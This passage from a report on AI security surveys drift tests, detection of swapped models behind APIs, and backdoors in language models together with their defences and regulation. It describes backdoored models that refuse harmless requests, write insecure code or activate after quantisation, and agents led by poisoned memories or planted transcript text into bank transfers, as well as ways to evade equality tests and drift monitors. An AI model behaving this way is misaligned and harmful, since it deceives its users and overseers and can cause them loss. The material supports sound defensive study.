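The index also has no finite value if a category was empty in the reference data. This is a drawback because a tester would want to notice a completely new kind of input. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that can handle empty categories.

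The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on numbers without sorting them into categories. For each value $x$, the tester finds the share of observations at or below it in each period, $F_1(x)$ and $F_2(x)$, and takes the largest gap:

$$
D = \max_x \lvert F_1(x) - F_2(x) \rvert
$$

If half of all applicants used to earn less than $40,000 and 40% do now, the gap at that point is 0.10. With 1,000 applicants from each period, any gap above about 0.06 is significant at the 5% level. The test needs individual values of one numerical variable. Its standard cut-offs assume that the variable is continuous, so they don't apply directly to categories. It can also miss a change in how two variables combine, such as young applicants starting to ask for the large loans that older ones used to request.

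A kernel two-sample test can compare whole images, texts or records. It needs samples from both periods and a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how similar two items are. The test statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$
\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]
$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are two items from the earlier period, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the later one, and $k$ is the kernel. Suppose the kernel counts the positions at which two 50-token answers have the same token. If two answers from the same period match at 30 positions on average, but answers from different periods match at only 20, the result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20. To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles all the answers into two new groups and recomputes the statistic, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of at least 20, the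 difference is significant. The test compares every pair of items, so 1,000 items from each period require about two million comparisons. It can detect only differences that affect the kernel.

### Waiting for the right answers

None of these tests measures accuracy. Inputs can change without making the model less accurate, and a model can start making mistakes on inputs that look the same as before. To measure accuracy, the tester needs the right answers, which often arrive late. Suppose a lender uses a model to predict which borrowers will default within a year. If an economic shock in January makes the predictions worse, the lender won't have complete results for January's loans until the following January. At 1,000 loans a month, it will have made 12,000 more by then. The lender will also never find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

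For some tasks, the tester can pay people to label a sample straight away. Labelling about 200 randomly chosen photographs, for example, would usually be enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%. Lenders can't label a loan until the borrower repays or defaults, so they monitor the model's inputs as an early warning.

An early warning is useful only if its threshold is related to accuracy. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) notes that reference data contain no examples of drift from which to choose a threshold. The researchers set one in advance, then checked how well it separated periods of stable and unstable performance. They used the date of a state-of-emergency declaration as the start of the drift, but the real change probably began earlier, so some apparent false alarms may have been early detections.

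### Detecting a changed model behind an interface

A company that uses a model over the internet can't check the hash of the model's weights. It can send the same prompts at regular intervals and compare the answers, but language models generate text partly at random, so answers vary even if the model stays the same. The company therefore has to compare many answers from each date.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used the kernel test for this, with the token-matching kernel described above. They had each model continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, an average of ten times each. They then compared the original models with versions that had a watermark or were quantised, meaning that their weights were stored less precisely to save money. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples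 of program code more than half the time, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave different answers from those produced by Meta's published weights. The answers from Perplexity's version of one model differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5-turbo's did.

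Later researchers found the test easier to defeat. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large model with answers from its quantised copy. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. With smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the copy. A dishonest supplier could also recognise fixed test prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

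Some services return log probabilities along with the text. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely next tokens. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average log probabilities from two periods. Averaging is necessary because the numbers vary slightly with the supplier's hardware and with the other requests it is processing.

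Only 23% of the services reachable on OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin and Le Merrer helped develop a method that needs only text, described in the 2026 work that detected the Mistral switch. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost equally probable. With randomness set to the minimum, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these can produce either of the two. A tiny change in the model's weights can make one of them stop appearing. To find such prompts, the tester tries many short ones three times each and keeps those that give different answers. This worked for about three quarters of 131 commercial services.

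The table compares the methods on open models that the researchers had altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise. Many of the changes were much smaller than those in Gao and colleagues' own experiments.

| Test | What the service must return | ROC-AUC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | Text | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | Text | 0.67 | $146 |
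| Log probabilities | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Nearly tied prompts | Text | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from a later experiment with a somewhat different set of models, so its score is only roughly comparable. In the log-probability experiments, every method had difficulty detecting a model fine-tuned with a small LoRA adapter, because the adapter changed the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

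Chauvin and colleagues tested both low-cost methods on commercial services. Using log probabilities, they monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Two of the suppliers they contacted replied, but neither would give details. Using nearly tied prompts, they found lasting changes in eight of 53 services within 23 days. Neither method can show whether the supplier altered the model or only the software and hardware that run it.

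Honest changes to settings can also set off alarms. A supplier may make the model's answers more or less random, or add standing instructions to every request. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for such changes. The tester runs the advertised model locally and scores how unlikely that model would be to give each of the service's answers. A change in settings tends to shift all the scores together, so the test adjusts for the overall shift and counts the answers that still look very unusual.

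*API-TAIL* reports that when 10% of answers came from a substitute model, its test had a median power of 0.99 with 200 requests. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of 26 honest services. But in one of the 16 combinations, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, the test never detected the substitution at the 10% rate. An adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test had no power in the two settings where the tests were compared.

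*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar attempt to distinguish changes in a model's settings from substitutions of another model. Its test flagged 78% of substitutions and 8% of small changes in randomness, but also 61% of cases in which the same model reasoned for more or less time.

Passing a drift test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, and warns that passing it doesn't certify that a reseller supplies the right model. A pass means only that the test found no difference on the prompts it used.

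### Can these tests tell drift from poisoning?

The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners says that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, and that abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. It gives no evidence for this rule, and its own example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres is an abrupt change that isn't an attack.

An attacker can poison a model gradually. Suppose the lender's model keeps learning from new applications, and an attacker submits enough false ones to move one percentage point from low to high risk each week. If the lender compares each week with the one before, the index never reaches 0.001. If the lender compares each week with the original data, the index is 0.063 after ten weeks and 0.24 after 20, still just below the upper threshold. With 1,000 applications in each sample, Ba's test against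 the original data would typically give a significant result after about five weeks, but it would also do so if the lender's real customers had changed in this way.

To tell drift from an attack, the lender needs to know where the new applications came from. Thousands of unrelated customers would suggest drift, while a few recently opened accounts would suggest an attack. This helps only if there are enough poisoned examples for the test to detect. An attacker planting a backdoor may need just a few hundred examples, and can choose ones that leave every category's share unchanged.

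Developers usually respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data. If poisoning caused the drift and nobody checks those data, retraining makes the problem worse because the model learns from the poisoned examples.

### Why a dormant backdoor causes no drift

If a backdoor was present when the buyer recorded the reference data, it causes no drift until a trigger arrives, because the model goes on behaving exactly as before. Even then the effect may be far too small to measure. Suppose that one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, which moves the model's answer from a category with a 50% share to one with a 20% share. The shares become 49.999% and 20.001%, and the index is

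$$
-0.00001 \ln\frac{0.49999}{0.5} + 0.00001 \ln\frac{0.20001}{0.2} \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}
$$

This is more than 100 million times smaller than the usual alarm level of 0.10. Ba's test would need about 17 billion observations from each period to reach its cut-off. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does no better, because a change to one input in 100,000 can't move the largest gap it measures by more than 0.00001. The change would be obvious if the tester gave the trigger its own category, but that requires knowing the trigger.

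A supplier who adds a backdoor in a later update changes the model. Chauvin and colleagues' methods might detect that change, since they can often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. However, they were not tested on edits designed to leave ordinary answers unchanged, such as Lazarus. An alarm would also look the same as one caused by a routine update.

### What official guidance asks for

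The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the NSA both helped write the joint guidance. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages federal agencies, military contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. The NSA lists drift as one of the guidance's three main areas of risk, alongside the data supply chain and maliciously modified data.

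Under the guidance, organisations should monitor inputs and outputs, compare the distribution of new data with that of the training data, and regularly update the model with current data. They should also clean the data before every round of training and repeat verification whenever new data or user feedback enters the model. An organisation that updated its model without these checks could retrain it on poisoned data. The guidance recommends continuous monitoring for high-stakes uses such as healthcare but otherwise lets each organisation choose the interval, and it sets no numerical threshold for drift.

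The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the Pentagon's own test teams, warns that AI systems change so quickly that results from particular tests may not support later decisions about buying or engineering them. It calls for continuous validation of learning systems after they enter service. It also covers the test strategy frameworks of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The first edition left the problems specific to testing generative AI, including large language models, to later editions.

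## Why is testing only at acquisition not enough?

An acquisition test covers one version of a model in one configuration, using the detection methods available at the time. Few companies keep running the model exactly as they tested it.

| Change after purchase | Does the weights file change? | What the original test no longer covers |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's update | Yes | The whole model |
| Buyer's fine-tuning | Yes | Whatever the new data taught the model |
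| Compression | Yes | Behaviour that depends on small differences in the weights |
| New adapter | No, the adapter is a separate file | The adapter and its effect on the model |
| New memory or retrieved documents | No | Instructions hidden in the text |
| New tool or permission | No | The damage that a backdoor could do |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) extends the definition of a backdoor to include retrieved documents, which the surrounding software looks up and gives to the model along with the user's question. The trigger becomes a condition $T(x, e, m, h)$, where $x$ is the user's input, $e$ is what the system reads from its surroundings, $m$ is its stored memory, and $h$ is the harness, the software that supplies the model's instructions, tools and permissions. A planted memory can make a clean model act as if it had a backdoor,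 and scanning the weights again would not detect this because they have not changed.

AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, planted poisoned records in the memories and document collections of three kinds of agent. It succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify it for use in a different harness. Matsuoka found no public report, up to August 2026, of a real attack that combined a dormant implant with widespread destruction, although researchers have demonstrated the parts separately.

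### Backdoors that compression or fine-tuning activates

Developers often compress a model by quantisation, which rounds its weights, so they differ slightly from the ones the tester examined. In 2025 Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this difference by creating language models that behaved normally at full precision but misbehaved after conversion to GGUF, a compressed format popular for running models on personal computers. Compression increased the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points, of content promoting something the attacker had chosen by 85.0 points, and of refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points. A buyer who tested only the original file before running the compressed one would have missed this behaviour.

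Compression doesn't reliably remove an ordinary backdoor. For *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences for language models, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors that made a Llama 2 model refuse any request containing a trigger. The average attack success rate was 84.1% before the model was compressed by quantisation and 81.5% after.

The buyer's own fine-tuning can also be the trigger. *You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Gloaguen and colleagues in which compromised models seemed harmless until a user fine-tuned them on ordinary data. The models then inserted advertising, answered harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A buyer might reasonably have expected fine-tuning to make a suspect model safer, because it weakened the backdoor in most of the fine-tuning experiments described earlier. The buyer needs to test the model again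 after fine-tuning it, in the form in which it will run.

### Dates, events and people that the test left out

A language model gets the date only from its input, so a tester can type a future year into a prompt and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Future events are harder to anticipate. In 2024, Price and colleagues trained models with backdoors that activated on news headlines from after the models' training data ended. A tester can invent future headlines but cannot know whether they resemble the real ones closely enough to activate such a backdoor.

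A date works better as a trigger for some behaviours than for others. When Li and colleagues used "2024" to make four models express a chosen sentiment, it worked only 5 to 13% of the time, perhaps because such numbers are too ordinary for a model to associate with a new behaviour. The same kind of trigger made the models answer harmful requests 79 to 93% of the time.

The condition missing from acquisition tests can also be a particular person's voice. Krčo and colleagues trained speech-recognition models to produce false transcripts whenever the speaker was the actor Judi Dench, talking normally. They used as little as two minutes of real recordings, plus 18 minutes of cloned speech. The backdoor replaced her words with "I am hacked" in 90.2% of new recordings for one model and 97.0% for another, and it misfired on 1.7% and 0%, respectively, of a set of recordings of other people. In another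 version, the model added text to the transcript requesting a $5,000 bank transfer. When the researchers passed these transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank, the agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

A test set without that speaker would miss the backdoor. If the target is a chief executive who joins a year after the purchase, nobody would have had a reason to include their voice. But the attack sometimes left other traces. On one standard set of recordings, the first model's word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%, which a buyer could notice by comparing it with the original model. Fine-tuning on clean speech removed the backdoor.

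### Hashes, retesting and stored copies

The buyer can at least make sure that the tested model is the one in use. Immediately after the test, the buyer computes a hash of each file and signs the list of hashes with a secret key. The software that loads the model checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list, and does not start if either check fails. Without the signature, an intruder who can replace a model file could often replace the list of hashes too. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a common format for signing models.

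The list should include every adapter, the tokeniser (the file that sets how the model splits text into tokens), the standing instructions and the settings. Retrieved documents and memory change too often for a fixed hash to be practical, so the buyer has to record where each entry came from and who can add new ones.

A hash can show that a file has changed, but it can't show whether the change is dangerous. The buyer therefore needs to decide in advance which changes require a new test. A supplier's update requires the full set of tests, because even a small update can contain a backdoor. If the model is compressed, the buyer can compare the original and compressed versions on the same prompts and scan the compressed file. Giving the agent a new document doesn't require another scan of the weights, but the document may contain instructions that the agent should not obey.

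Retesting an unchanged model is also useful, because detection methods improve. A company that adopted a Llama model in 2024 could not have used BAIT, which Shen and colleagues published in 2025, or Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026. It can run both now if it kept the model files. An attacker who adjusted a backdoor to evade the public detectors of 2024 could not have tested it against later ones. A company that uses a model over the internet does not have the files, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version it used.

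### STRIP

Some backdoors will still get through, so buyers can also watch for triggers while the model is in use. STRIP, which Yansong Gao and colleagues proposed in 2019 for image classifiers, relies on the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in a picture. It works as follows:

1. Make about 100 copies of the incoming picture and blend each with a different clean picture.
2. Run the classifier on every blend.
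3. Measure how uncertain the answers are, using their average entropy.
4. Reject the picture if the entropy is unusually low.

For $N$ blends, the average entropy is

$$
H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} p_{n,i}\,\log_2 p_{n,i}
$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for blend $n$. Suppose that the classifier sees an ordinary stop sign blended with another road sign and divides its probability equally among four classes. The entropy of that answer is 2 bits. If the stop sign has a sticker that triggers a backdoor, the classifier may still be 99% sure that the blend is a speed-limit sign, with an entropy of only about 0.08 bits.

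The buyer sets STRIP's threshold using clean pictures. When it was set to reject 1% of those, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered pictures in Gao's tests on handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on almost any picture. If a sticker affects only stop signs, blending in another picture may hide the stop sign and keep the backdoor from activating. Blending may also make a tint over the whole image too faint to activate it. The method requires about 100 extra model runs for every input. There is also no obvious way to blend two sentences.

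### ConfGuard

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) monitors a language model's output instead. If an attacker poisons 10% of a dataset of 10,000 examples with the same target sentence and trains for three passes, the model is trained on that sentence 3,000 times but on each clean example only three times. The model learns the sentence so thoroughly that, once it starts to produce it, it assigns every token a probability close to 1. Ordinary writing usually has points where several words could come next.

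ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99%. It raises an alarm when the count reaches ten and resets the count to zero whenever a token's probability falls below the threshold. The next table gives averages over five kinds of trigger, including rare words, sentence structures and writing styles.

| Model | Dataset | Triggered answers caught | Clean answers flagged |
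|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Social reasoning questions | 99.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama | General conversation | 99.3% | 5.3% |
| Llama | Common-sense questions | 97.0% | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek | Social reasoning questions | 99.8% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek | General conversation | 99.7% | 3.8% |
| DeepSeek | Common-sense questions | 97.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen | Social reasoning questions | 99.7% | 1.4% |
| Qwen | General conversation | 98.8% | 6.0% |
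| Qwen | Common-sense questions | 94.1% | 18.6% |

ConfGuard adds almost no delay. An average answer took 5.44 seconds with it and 5.42 seconds without it. The average was 13.12 seconds with CleanGen, a competing method that compares each token with the prediction of a second, trusted model.

The false alarms are more of a problem. If one request in 100,000 contains a trigger and ConfGuard flags 5% of clean answers, it will raise about 5,000 false alarms for each real one. The tests also limited answers to 50 tokens, and a longer answer has more chances to contain ten confident tokens in a row. Such runs are also more likely in predictable text. If each token independently has a 50% chance of passing the threshold, the next ten will all pass about once in 1,000 times, compared with about once in nine if the chance is 80%. Program code and standard legal phrases could therefore cause many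 false alarms. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had a high false-alarm rate on common-sense questions because it had seen similar ones in training.

Like BAIT, ConfGuard is limited to backdoors with a nearly fixed response. Its main experiments used a fixed command that downloads and runs a program, and further tests used two other fixed targets. ConfGuard would probably miss the gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments, which is hard to predict by design. It could also miss a short fixed command. The Lazarus command is about seven tokens long, so it would not reach the ten-token threshold unless the text around it was equally predictable.

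The National Academies recommend testing such monitors with a simulated backdoor attack. A buyer can plant a known backdoor in a spare copy of the model, trigger it and see whether the monitor responds. A response would show that the monitor works, but only for backdoors similar to the planted one.

### Rollback and replacement

A positive test result is often a false alarm, so the buyer first has to confirm it. In the meantime, removing an agent's permissions limits what a backdoor can do. Matsuoka points out that a model running on a machine without a network connection can't send data to anyone, whatever its weights contain.

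Rolling back to an earlier version helps if a recent update or adapter introduced the backdoor, but if the supplier planted it before the first release, every version may have it. A backup can also contain the planted memory or document that caused the problem, so Matsuoka recommends rebuilding everything the system stores, not just the model.

Agents that exchange messages can reinfect one another after a partial clean-up. Matsuoka gives an example, with invented figures, of two groups of agents. An infection would die out in either group if it were isolated, but messages between the groups make each generation of infections about 9% larger than the last. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can store reduces each generation to about 38% of the previous one, so the infection dies out.

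Replacing the model with one from another supplier removes a backdoor in the weights, but it can be slow, as DoorDash's six-month estimate suggests, and the replacement needs testing too. These drawbacks are why there is so much interest in repairing a model that already works.

### TrojAI's repair rounds

The TrojAI programme added contests in repair after its first phase. A repair can fail by leaving the backdoor in place or by damaging the model, so Reese and colleagues use a score called fidelity that penalises both:

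$$
\text{Fidelity} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{before}}}
$$

A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 9% and clean accuracy from 80% to 76% scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The first factor is 1 for a clean model, so only lost accuracy reduces the score.

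The teams tried a wide range of methods. One, called SEAM, trains the model on random labels until it forgets both its main task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the main task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Other methods blur the input image to weaken the trigger, or remove neurons that the backdoor seems to use.

The best reported method for image classifiers, from the research institute SRI, trains a separate network to recognise the activations that a trigger causes. It then either rejects the input or corrects the activations so that the classifier gives the right answer.

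| Method | Attack success rate afterwards | Clean accuracy of backdoored models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weights | 24% | 71% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 0.97 |

The report's text gives the last score as 0.94 instead of 0.97, but either is a strong result. SRI trained the correcting network on 288 labelled traffic-sign classifiers, half of them with small patches as triggers, so the network had plenty of examples to learn from. In a separate test, replacing the method's reference pictures with pictures of other kinds of object raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%. The method also doesn't change the model's weights, so the backdoor stays in the model file and the correction has to run for as long as anyone uses the model.

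Repair worked much less well for language models. In the October 2024 round, the organisers measured accuracy with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The best submission on the leaderboard reproduced in the report scored 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after repair.

Even the score of 0.52 overstates how well the method worked. The leaderboard averages imply that about three in seven of the models were clean, so a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored about 0.43. One competing submission cut the attack success rate further, to 40.5%, but its repaired models scored only 25% on the exam, the same as guessing on questions with four options.

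### The BackdoorLLM benchmark

Li and colleagues ran a larger comparison of defences on one Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They used five kinds of trigger and two target behaviours, with the trigger making the model either refuse ordinary requests or answer harmful ones that it should have refused. The table gives the average attack success rate after each defence.

| Defence | Refusing ordinary requests | Answering harmful requests |
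|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantisation | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning (removing weights) | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Changing how the model picks tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

CROW trains the model further so that its activations change more consistently from layer to layer. CleanGen replaces a token when a second, trusted model assigns it a much lower probability than the original model does.

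The paper's table of defences gives 96.1% for harmful answers with no defence, which would mean every defence helped a little. The 96.1% seems to be a copying error, because the five figures behind that average are identical to the paper's results for a different task, sentiment classification. The paper's earlier results for harmful answers average 84.2%. Compared with that figure, five of the six defences made almost no difference.

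The backdoored models answered about a third of harmful requests even without a trigger, so CleanGen's 42.2% means it removed most of the trigger's effect. But CleanGen needs a second model that is known to be clean and splits text into tokens the same way, and a buyer who has one might prefer to use that model instead.

Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning counteracts the repair by weakening a model's safety training. The gap between the two columns may also arise because a refusal is a short, standard phrase that a defence can learn to suppress, while harmful answers differ from one request to the next.

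### Planting a dummy backdoor

A later method did far better on harmful answers. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first tested whether different backdoors use similar mechanisms inside a model. For a trigger $t$, they measured the average change that it causes in the activations of layer $l$:

$$
\text{TAC}_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big]
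$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts and $h_l$ is the activation at layer $l$. When two triggers of the same kind, such as two writing styles, both made the model give harmful answers, the activation changes they caused had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For some pairs of different kinds, such as a word and a writing style, the similarity was 0.6 to 0.8.

This suggests that damaging one backdoor might damage another. The defender therefore plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, the word "BadMagic", then trains the model to refuse harmful requests containing it. Huang, Puri and colleagues also used a second backdoor to remove an unknown one from a coding agent.

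The next table shows the attack success rate of the original backdoor in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. BEEAR is an earlier removal method that adjusts the model's internal representations.

| Unknown trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 7.1% |
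| Grammatical pattern | 77.8% | 24.2% | 16.2% | 2.0% |

A separate language model rated the repaired Llama models slightly more helpful than before. BEEAR, by contrast, cut the first model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. Iwahana and colleagues report that their own method caused no substantial loss of quality. This is true of Llama but less true of Mistral, whose scores fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

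The defender has to know what the backdoor does, but not what triggers it. Planting and removing a dummy that made the model insult users did not reliably remove a backdoor that unlocked harmful answers. A buyer who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its purpose could plant and remove several dummies, but this would take longer and might damage the model. The experiments also did not include an attacker who knows about the method and designs a backdoor whose internal effects are unlike the dummy's.

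### Why nobody can certify a repaired model

Iwahana and colleagues had planted the original backdoor and knew its trigger, so they could report that it worked on only one of 99 prompts after the repair. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this. After the same repair, the buyer would know only that the dummy trigger no longer works and that ordinary answers are still good, and both could be true while the original backdoor still worked.

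A reconstructed trigger helps only partly. It may not match the real one exactly, and training the model to ignore it can leave the real trigger working, as happened with adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents*. The model may also have a second backdoor that nobody has looked for.

Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. They recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where models come from, filters on live inputs and continuous monitoring. A buyer who needs more certainty about the weights would have to retrain the model from scratch with trusted code and data, which few can afford for a large language model.

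### What the rules require

Under American defence guidance, one test is not enough. The Department of Defense's guidebook for test teams says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It advises testers to join development early and make sure that a system's requirements can be tested. The guidebook is only advice, so a programme office has to turn it into contract terms and test plans.

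In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) took an invented AI project and an ordinary software project through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. At each point where a project had to produce a document or make a decision, they checked whether the Pentagon's rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance.

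The rules covered delivery in stages and general cybersecurity well. They gave weak or no direction on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and handling drift. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but project staff have to find and interpret them. Lugo and Davis recommend a version of the pathway designed for AI. They reviewed the documents in force in November 2025. Their project was invented, so it can't show how well real offices cope.

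Congress has since added to these rules. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to include that framework in its contracting rules. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering by adversaries and security monitoring. The Act also requires the Pentagon to exclude AI made by DeepSeek. Matsuoka rejects national origin as evidence of a backdoor, because anyone who later fine-tunes, merges or compresses a model can add one. A ban may still make sense as protection against a supplier the government doesn't trust, but it doesn't replace testing the models that remain.

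Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to ensure that the systems are accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. Systems that keep learning after release also need protection against feedback loops, in which a model's own biased outputs influence its later training. A buyer who substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take on these duties.

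Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU legislators agreed on in 2026 move the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

| Rule | Who has to act | What it asks for after acceptance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
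| Pentagon test guidebook | Government test teams | Continuous validation of systems that learn | Advice |
| Software Acquisition Pathway | Pentagon software projects | General security, with little on retraining or drift | In force |
| Defense authorisation act for 2026 | The Pentagon, then its contractors | A framework that includes security monitoring | Law, carried out through later rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Security throughout the lifecycle | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

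None of these sets a detection rate that a backdoor test must reach or specifies how often a buyer must repeat the test. A provider could meet a duty to take "appropriate" measures with a test that finds only simple backdoors.

### The case for testing at acquisition

Acquisition tests are still worth running because they are fairly cheap and happen while the buyer can refuse the model, ask for the supplier's records or choose a competitor. Once other software depends on the model, responding to a suspicious result is much more expensive. Acquisition tests also supply the signed hashes and reference answers that later checks depend on.

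Continuous testing also has drawbacks. If a monitor wrongly stopped 5% of the 80,000 exchanges that Airbnb's assistant handles each day, about 4,000 of them would need another answer or review by a person. Staff who deal with that many false alarms may start to ignore them. Retesting every update also delays fixes for known faults, and a company might reasonably decide that a published vulnerability is more urgent than a possible backdoor.

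The sensible amount of testing therefore depends on what the model can do. A model that sorts holiday photographs may need only an acquisition test and a check of its hash. An agent that can run commands or move money justifies a new test after each important change and some monitoring between tests. To reduce computation, Reese and colleagues suggest running a fast, less accurate filter on every input, then applying slower, more accurate methods to the inputs it rejects.
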